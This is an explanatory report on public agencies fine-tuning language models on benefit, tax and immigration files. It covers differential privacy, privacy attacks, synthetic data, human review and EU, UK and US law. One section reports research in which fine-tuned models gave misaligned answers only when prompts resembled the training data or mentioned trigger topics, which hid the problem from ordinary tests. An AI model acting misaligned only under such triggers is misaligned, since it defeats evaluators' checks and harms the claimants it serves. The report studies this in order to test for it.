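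### How differential privacy works

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the formal definition of differential privacy:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here A is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, typically less than one divided by the size of the dataset.

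The definition limits how accurate membership inference can be. Suppose an attack wrongly flags 0.1% of people who are not in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the attack can correctly flag at most 0.27% of the people who are, which is e¹ (about 2.7) times the false positive rate. Against one unprotected model, the attack by Ilić and colleagues correctly flagged 98.1% at the same false positive rate. With ε at 4, the limit rises to 5.5%. With ε at 8, it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out a successful attack, although real attacks may correctly flag far fewer people.

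To train a model this way, the program picks a random batch of records and calculates how each one would change the weights. It shrinks any change whose overall size exceeds a limit, C. It then adds the changes together, adds random noise and divides by the number of records in the batch:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right]$$

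B is the number of records and gᵢ is the change from record i. If a record would change two weights by 3 and 4, the overall size of the change is 5. With a size limit of 1, the program reduces the changes to 0.6 and 0.8.

Suppose the noise is typically about 1, and each of 1,000 records would change a weight by 0.1 in the same direction. Together they would change it by 100, so the noise hardly matters. If only one record would change that weight, the noise hides its 0.1 change. The model can therefore learn a rule that applies to many claims without learning the amount of one woman's savings.

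### When one person appears in 40 files

Many studies protect one record at a time, which is not enough when a person has several. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that a model can still memorize facts repeated across someone's records, such as a bank account number.

Suppose an agency protects each file with an ε of 0.5, and one claimant has 40 files from claims, renewals and appeals. Including one file can raise the probability of any result by a factor of up to about 1.65, ignoring δ. Under the simple rule that Chua and colleagues describe, ε for all 40 files is 40 times larger, or 20, and the factor rises to about 485 million. Tighter calculations exist for the usual training method, but people with more files still get weaker protection.

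The agency can limit how many files it uses from each person and add enough noise to cover them all. It can also have the program pick people instead of files, average the changes from each person's files and limit the size of that average. Chua and colleagues tested both approaches on small models. With up to ten emails from each sender, an ε of 8 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 19.5 to 28.5.

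A file can also concern several people. The single parent's file mentions £2,000 that belongs to her mother, so protecting only the claimant could expose the mother. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, link each record to everyone it concerns and select records so that nobody appears in more than a set number. Their method favours records that involve fewer people, so a benefits agency using it would probably discard more files from large families.

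The method needs a list of everyone each record concerns. Emails provide one in their address fields, but case notes often don't. The guarantee also covers only what a person's records contain, not the fact that they exist. Ganesh and colleagues think realistic attacks on this gap are unlikely, but an agency with fraud files would need to be sure of this, because the existence of a fraud file is sensitive.

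Retraining weakens the protection further because privacy loss adds up each time the same data are analyzed (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). If someone's files went into five yearly models, each with an ε of 2, the total ε by simple addition would be 10.

### What private training costs

Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, provide the closest test to casework. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion weights on 44,778 hospital discharge summaries to predict diagnosis codes, and scored the predictions by F1. In the method they call distillation, they trained two larger models with differential privacy to write artificial notes and predict their codes, then trained the small model on this output.

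| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 6 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (no ε) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 3 hours |
| Private training | 0.26 | 0.30 | 5–10 hours |
| Distillation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 38–49 hours |
| Private artificial notes | 0.22 | 0.22 | 14–15 hours |

Private training lowered the AUC of membership inference from 0.57 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. By this test alone, the hospital's model would have lost more than a third of its score for a small gain in privacy. A stronger attack would probably show a larger gain. Larger models tend to lose less accuracy under private training, so an agency with more computing power might give up less accuracy.

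*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, reduces privacy risks about as well as private training. However, Dufour and Duncan's ordinary model used LoRA and still leaked slightly. LoRA also offers no guarantee against better attacks.

For a model that drafts letters, invented facts may be a bigger problem than a lower score. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older 6-billion-weight model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. On AI products and related topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with a stricter ε of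 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so with an ε of 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

Human raters found a larger difference. In the more accurate articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of those from the model with an ε of 16. The private models learned only facts that recurred several times in the training data, and they produced false statements instead of leaving out what they had not learned. A private model that drafts decisions might likewise invent a condition for a rarely used exemption.

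The loss of accuracy can also be greater for small or unusual groups, because their records often produce larger changes to the weights, which the limit shrinks more. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested small neural networks on tables and images, and found that private training widened some gaps between groups, but not on every dataset or measure. Adjusting the training settings did not reliably solve the problem, and the adjustment itself leaks some private information. For language models, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports less stereotyping when models scored sentences, but no consistent improvement when they wrote text or answered questions. An agency therefore can't count on privacy protection to remove bias.

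### Removing duplicates and inventing records

Removing duplicates is an easy way to reduce memorization, but it can distort how often each decision appears in the training data. If an agency has 5,000 nearly identical refusal letters and keeps only one, the model will learn a much lower refusal rate. It is safer to remove the repeated personal details and keep one label for each decision.

An agency could instead train on synthetic records, which a model writes to resemble real ones. If the model that writes them had private training, anything made from its output keeps the same guarantee. The cost varies greatly with the task. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) trained classifiers on such text:

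| Training text | Accuracy on causes of death | Accuracy on book genres |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.896 | 0.472 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 0.884 | 0.375 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 0.877 | 0.288 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | 0.839 | 0.118 |

The autopsy result is encouraging, but the hospital models trained on private synthetic notes reached an F1 of only 0.22. An agency would have to test synthetic files on its own task before relying on them. The files would also tend to copy the original decisions, including wrongful refusals.

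Fine-tuning on synthetic text can increase leaks even when the text contains no real records. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on generated emails and legal questions. Attackers could then more easily recover email addresses from the models' original training data or tell which court opinions that data had included. If an agency trains a model on real case files and then on synthetic ones to improve its answers, the second round might make the real files easier to extract.

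### Checks before a model leaves

A secure research environment is a closed computer system in which approved people analyse confidential records and staff check any results before release. For example, the tax data Henderson and colleagues used stayed in a secured government repository, and their results were reviewed for confidential information.

Staff can check a table for cells that describe only a few people, but they can't find personal details by reading a model's billions of weights. In 2022, the British research project GRAIMATTER recommended that trusted research environments run simulated privacy attacks on a model before releasing it. For these attacks, staff need some records that the model was trained on and similar ones that it was not. They could also plant invented records in the training data and try to recover them from the model.

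Such a test covers only the attacks that staff try. A checker who looked only at the average result for Dufour and Duncan's ordinary model might have approved it, since 0.57 is close to guessing. A better check would also measure how many people an attack identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Keeping the model inside the environment is safer than releasing its weights, because staff can limit who uses it and how often. But an agency would need a much larger secure system for thousands of caseworkers to use the model.

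### Remedies that hide misalignment

An agency that can't find every wrong decision in its records might try to limit how those decisions affect the model's wider behaviour. It could mix good examples into the training data or train on them afterwards. It could also use inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. For case files, the added instruction might be "Decide this claim as an official with a refusal quota would". The model should then learn to refuse unfairly only when it receives that instruction, which the agency would leave out in normal use.

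Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that all three remedies can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and tested them on the usual general questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to answer in a code template, which made the prompts resemble the training data.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, with the code template |
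|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

Training on good examples afterwards worked best here, though it did not remove the problem entirely. Mixing in harmless examples only made the problem depend on the wording of the question. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisoned fish dishes, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

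The security-course experiment also looks less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, and the model behaved well on normal questions. When they presented the questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

Inoculation prompts can bring the behaviour back. In one test, after training with prompts that told the model to adopt an unexpected character, even an instruction never to do so triggered that character. If this happened in casework, telling a model to ignore refusal quotas could make it apply them. Inoculation worked better when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself. Repeating the exact training instruction then produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions produced none. This advantage did not appear in every model.

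Neither general safety tests nor content filters would reliably reveal this problem in casework. The agency should therefore ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, both in ordinary language and in the agency's own forms and letter templates. If 4.3% of answers are misaligned, a tester needs about 70 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. At 0.41%, the tester needs about 730.

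### Doing without fine-tuning

Retrieval keeps case files out of the model's weights, but the model keeps its original biases and can still copy old mistakes. Retrieval may also be less accurate than fine-tuning. In the audit of homelessness records, the fine-tuned model was far more accurate than the prompted one. The loss from using retrieval is probably smaller, because the prompted model could not look up similar cases and newer models are more capable. A fair test would compare retrieval with fine-tuning on the same files, but no agency seems to have published one.

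Training on a smaller sample exposes fewer people. It need not reduce accuracy much, since the Dutch birth predictions improved very little beyond about 100,000 people. But private training, which adds noise to protect individuals, works less well on small datasets. If the noise is about 1, dividing by a batch of 1,000 records reduces it to 0.001, while dividing by 100 reduces it only to 0.01. An agency that trains on fewer people may therefore have to accept weaker protection for each of them.

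For scoring, a simple model may be enough. One version of CNAF's new model is a logistic regression with 17 variables, and the agency has published how much each one matters. In that version, having a partner without work multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 1.3, a child over 19 by 1.5, and an in-work benefit above €250 a month by 2.7. Other things being equal, a household with all three has about 5.3 times the odds of one with none. Anyone can challenge those numbers, which is impossible with a language model's billions of weights.

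CNAF (2025) reports that in tests the simpler model found a higher share of files with large overpayments than the model it replaced, and larger amounts per file. CNAF also excluded sex, nationality, address and records of earlier checks, though other variables can still produce differences between groups. A model like this can't read case notes or draft a letter, but an agency that only wants to choose whom to check may not need those abilities.

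### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on risk scores, and considers this a predictable result of working under pressure. The measured evidence is mixed. In Michigan, nearly half of the fraud findings the state reviewed were wrong even when staff had taken part.

A technical fault gave staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Information from the calls probably helped them. An official who sees only a model's summary of a file has less chance of noticing a mistake.

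Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments across a wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to lose accuracy on decisions and do better at creating content. This suggests that human review may help more with the wording of a letter than with the decision in it.

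An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by adding drafts with known mistakes to their normal work. If they catch 150 of 200, their detection rate is 75%, give or take six percentage points. If the model drafts 10,000 letters a month and 5% are wrong, reviewers with that detection rate would catch 375 mistakes and miss 125. If the agency later trained a new model on the approved letters, the training data would include those 125 mistakes as correct examples signed by an official.

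To prevent this, staff could decide a random 5% of claims before seeing the model's draft. If a full decision takes 30 minutes and checking a draft takes 10, this would add about 170 hours of work a month. The agency would learn how often its staff and the model disagree, and gain 500 decisions a month that the model had not influenced.

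## When may a state train a model on the records it holds?

In the EU and the UK, a public body may train a model on its own records if the training is necessary for a task the law gives it and fits the purpose for which it collected the data. US law gives an agency more freedom with its own files and mainly restricts sharing them. None of the three appears to have a general statute about training on case files, so agencies must apply older rules on privacy and fair procedure. The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems used in benefits, immigration and courts, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties to December 2027.

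### Old data, new purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, an agency considers how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect those people and what safeguards apply. A legislature can authorise an incompatible use if this is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security or taxation.

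The single parent with £17,200 in savings sent in her bank statements to claim a benefit. Training a model to help officials decide claims for the same benefit is close to that purpose. Training one to select people for fraud investigations is further from it and could harm her more. Giving her file to an immigration ministry to train its own model is further still and would probably need specific legislation. No EU court seems to have ruled on any of these uses.

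The closest judgment is *Digi* (2022), in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an internet provider could copy customer data into a test database to fix errors, but not that it could keep the copy after finishing the tests. A model that has memorized case files raises a similar problem if the agency has to delete those files after two years.

An agency also needs a legal basis for the training. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", but the GDPR denies this basis to public authorities carrying out their tasks, so they usually need a task set out in law. Health data and other sensitive data need a further exception. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, draws attention to a strict ruling on this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under that ruling, if an organisation collects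 sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. A benefit file that includes a doctor's letter could easily be such a set.

Research is easier to justify, because the GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected if there are proper safeguards. However, its preamble states that statistical results should not support decisions about particular people. An agency that trained a model for statistics would therefore need a new legal justification to score claimants with it.

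### Are the weights personal data?

If a model's weights count as personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the files. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the agency or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

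Under this test, a model that drafts letters would be harder to defend as anonymous than one that outputs a single score, because its training answers contain names and addresses. Researchers recovered only a few exact names from hospital models, which would help an agency's case. But the EDPB also mentions membership inference, which works much better on fine-tuned models. A model designed to answer questions about named people in its training data can never be anonymous.

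The answer also affects what happens if the agency had no right to train on the files:

| After unlawful training | The EDPB's position |
|---|---|
| The same body uses a model that still holds personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the use is lawful |
| Another body uses such a model | It should first check how the developer got the data, including any ruling against the developer |
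| Someone makes the model anonymous before its use | The GDPR no longer covers the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use |

The last row leaves a gap because an agency could break the law to train a model, make the model anonymous and keep the benefit, although it might still face a penalty for the training. Anonymity also doesn't correct bad labels. A model trained on Robodebt files could pass the anonymity test and still estimate people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26. The GDPR would still apply whenever the agency entered a new claimant's details into the model.

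The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. It also does not analyse some of the questions that matter most to a public agency, including compatible purposes, sensitive data and automated decisions.

### Decisions without a person

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A national law can permit such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

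An agency can't avoid this rule just by having an official sign the letter. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A fraud score that officials nearly always follow might count too. The court didn't say how often an official has to disagree with a score before the decision is no longer automated.

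The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, benefits, housing and debt records, to flag people for possible fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) stopped the system because of its secrecy, ruling that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

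The court accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud. But the government had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model and indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. It also didn't automatically tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The judges therefore couldn't check whether the system used only the data it needed, or whether the safeguards against discrimination worked. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* highlights the risk to people in so-called problem neighbourhoods, where authorities used SyRI. The court found that nobody outside the government could tell whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and that the law gave people too little protection without that knowledge. It did not find that discrimination had actually occurred.

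This reasoning would be hard to apply to a fine-tuned language model, because a claimant couldn't check its weights even if the agency published them. The agency would probably have to offer other evidence, such as test results for different groups and a description of the training files. No court has yet decided whether such evidence would be enough.

### The AI Act's later deadlines

The AI Act's list of "high-risk" uses of AI includes deciding who gets or loses essential public benefits, examining asylum and visa applications, and helping judges interpret facts and law. Developers of these systems will have to examine their training data for bias and make it representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They will also have to design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies that use them will have to assess the effects on people's rights.

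These duties would have applied from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A state agency has until 2 August 2030 if it puts a system into service before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the change as a broad pause in AI regulation. The warning is fair because the GDPR still applies, but a benefits agency now has a reason to launch its system in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

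The Act's wording leaves other gaps. Rotterdam built a new model every year, and it is unclear whether retraining the same design on new files would count as a significant change. A model that only selects claims for checking might not count as evaluating eligibility. The preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative work from the law-enforcement category, so these duties may not apply to many audit models. The Act also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, without specifying whether an official's wrong decision is an "error" if the file records it accurately.

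The European Union's 2026 amendment made testing easier by letting more bodies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. This limited permission now also covers bodies that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other systems, where using the data is strictly necessary.

### Britain's 2025 changes

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the relevant changes took effect in February 2026. The Act lists purposes that automatically count as compatible with the one the data was collected for, including detecting crime and assessing tax. The Department for Work and Pensions would therefore find it easier to justify training a fraud model on old claims than a similar agency in the EU would.

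The training must still be necessary, and the department needs a legal basis for it. A team that wanted to use everyone's files would have to explain why a sample wouldn't be enough. The Dutch fertility predictions barely improved when the training data covered more than 100,000 people, which would make using everyone's files harder to justify.

The Act also replaced the general restriction on fully automated decisions. An organisation may now make them in most circumstances if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, ask for a human to step in and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, as many decisions on disability claims would. A decision is fully automated if no person has "meaningful involvement" in it. The Act sets no minimum for how long a reviewer must spend or how often they must disagree with the system, so it doesn't settle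 whether ten minutes spent checking a draft refusal is enough.

In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The Department for Work and Pensions says it doesn't use AI to deny payments, but because the Act allows computer decisions, this is a policy that a later government could change.

Equality law also requires agencies to investigate whether their models are biased. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the training data confidential, but this did not excuse the police. An agency that can't test its model for racial bias because few claimants answered the equality questions might face the same criticism.

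### American files and the agency next door

The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets employees use their own agency's records when they need them for their duties. An agency that trains a model internally doesn't have to pass anything like the GDPR's compatibility test. To share records with another agency, it needs an exception or the written consent of the person the records are about. One exception covers a "routine use" that the agency has announced publicly and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records.

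The US Privacy Act generally protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does little for asylum applicants and many others with immigration files. It defines a system of records as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by name or another identifier. A model's weights don't store separate records that officials can look up, but an official could type a name into a prompt and get an answer. Whether that makes the model a system of records is an open question.

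The federal government has been pushing for more sharing of records. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) presents access across agencies as a way to detect overpayments and fraud. The order also covers data from state programmes that receive federal money, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, from the watchdog group POGO, argues that the order is not really about efficiency and helps deportation efforts at the expense of privacy. However, an executive order can't override a statute, and a strict statute governs tax returns.

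Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress tightened after the Watergate scandal, makes tax information confidential unless an exception applies. One exception lets the IRS use the information for tax administration, which plausibly includes training a model to choose which returns to audit. Using it for immigration enforcement requires a different exception, which covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

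The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that in 2025 ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289. For about 90% of these, the IRS had matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing the address ICE supplied with the one in its own records. The law required ICE to supply the taxpayer's address, but the procedure only checked that field for a five- or nine-digit number. Some entries read "Unknown Address". Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* reports a trial judge's remark that "Don't Care 12345" would have worked.

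Two appeal rulings reached different results because they addressed different questions. In February, the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block the agreement between the agencies because the tax code allows the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations on a valid request. In September, the same court upheld an order against the procedure the agencies had actually used. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure handled millions of records "without any individual review" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

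The requirements applied in these two cases would make it difficult to train a model on shared tax data, though neither case involved training. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in a particular investigation may receive the information, and they may use it solely for that investigation. At ICE, one employee received all the responses. A training team that wants a million tax records to find general patterns has no particular investigation.

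A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using or "otherwise acting upon" the addresses. Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the court found ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping criminal and civil uses apart. If ICE had trained a model on the addresses, using that model might well breach the order, though the court had no reason to consider this. Separating the two uses would also be much harder in a model's weights than in a spreadsheet. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that appeal judges sounded sceptical of the government's case in October. There is no sign of a ruling yet.

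### When a wrong record has already shaped a model

Suppose the single parent proves that £2,000 of the savings belongs to her mother. In the EU or the UK, she can have the figure in her file corrected. If the model's weights still contain her personal data, she could argue that the agency has to correct those too. The law doesn't say whether the agency would have to retrain the model or could filter its answers instead. If the weights are anonymous, she has no right to have them corrected.

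In *YS* (2014), a case about Dutch residence permits, the Court of Justice held that the facts about an applicant in a file are personal data, but an official's legal analysis is not itself personal data. Someone who disagrees with the analysis generally has to appeal the decision rather than request a correction. A successful appeal doesn't automatically change a model already trained on the original refusal.

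Erasure is a weaker remedy against the state, because it doesn't apply where an agency needs the data for a legal duty or public task. Regulators can order an agency to stop unlawful processing or delete data, and in a serious case the agency could have to delete the model.

In the US, the Privacy Act lets people ask an agency to amend inaccurate records and sue if it refuses. Congress excluded disputes over tax liability, so a taxpayer can't use the Act to correct an IRS record of a wrongly disallowed credit. The Act also requires agencies to keep the records they use in decisions about a person accurate enough to treat that person fairly. It is uncertain whether this requirement protects a person from a model trained on other people's inaccurate records.

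That gap matters because deleting the single parent's file would hardly change a model trained on thousands of similar refusals. The next person it harms may not be in the training data at all, in which case she has no training record to correct and depends on getting reasons and a proper appeal.

The strongest protection in European law is the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. It is unclear whether anyone can use this right before December 2027, because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but did not expressly postpone the right itself.

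American courts can reach a similar result through the constitutional right to due process. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho ruled against a formula that set care budgets for people with disabilities, partly because the historical data behind it was flawed. The case is an unusually close precedent for a model trained on bad records, though one trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

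A language model's stated reasons may have had nothing to do with its decision, so a letter could satisfy a duty to give reasons and still leave the claimant contesting reasons that played no part in the outcome. She would also need to know what the model had learned from. The GDPR generally requires an agency to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, but does not expressly require the agency to tell a later claimant which past decisions it used as training labels or how many of them a tribunal had overturned.
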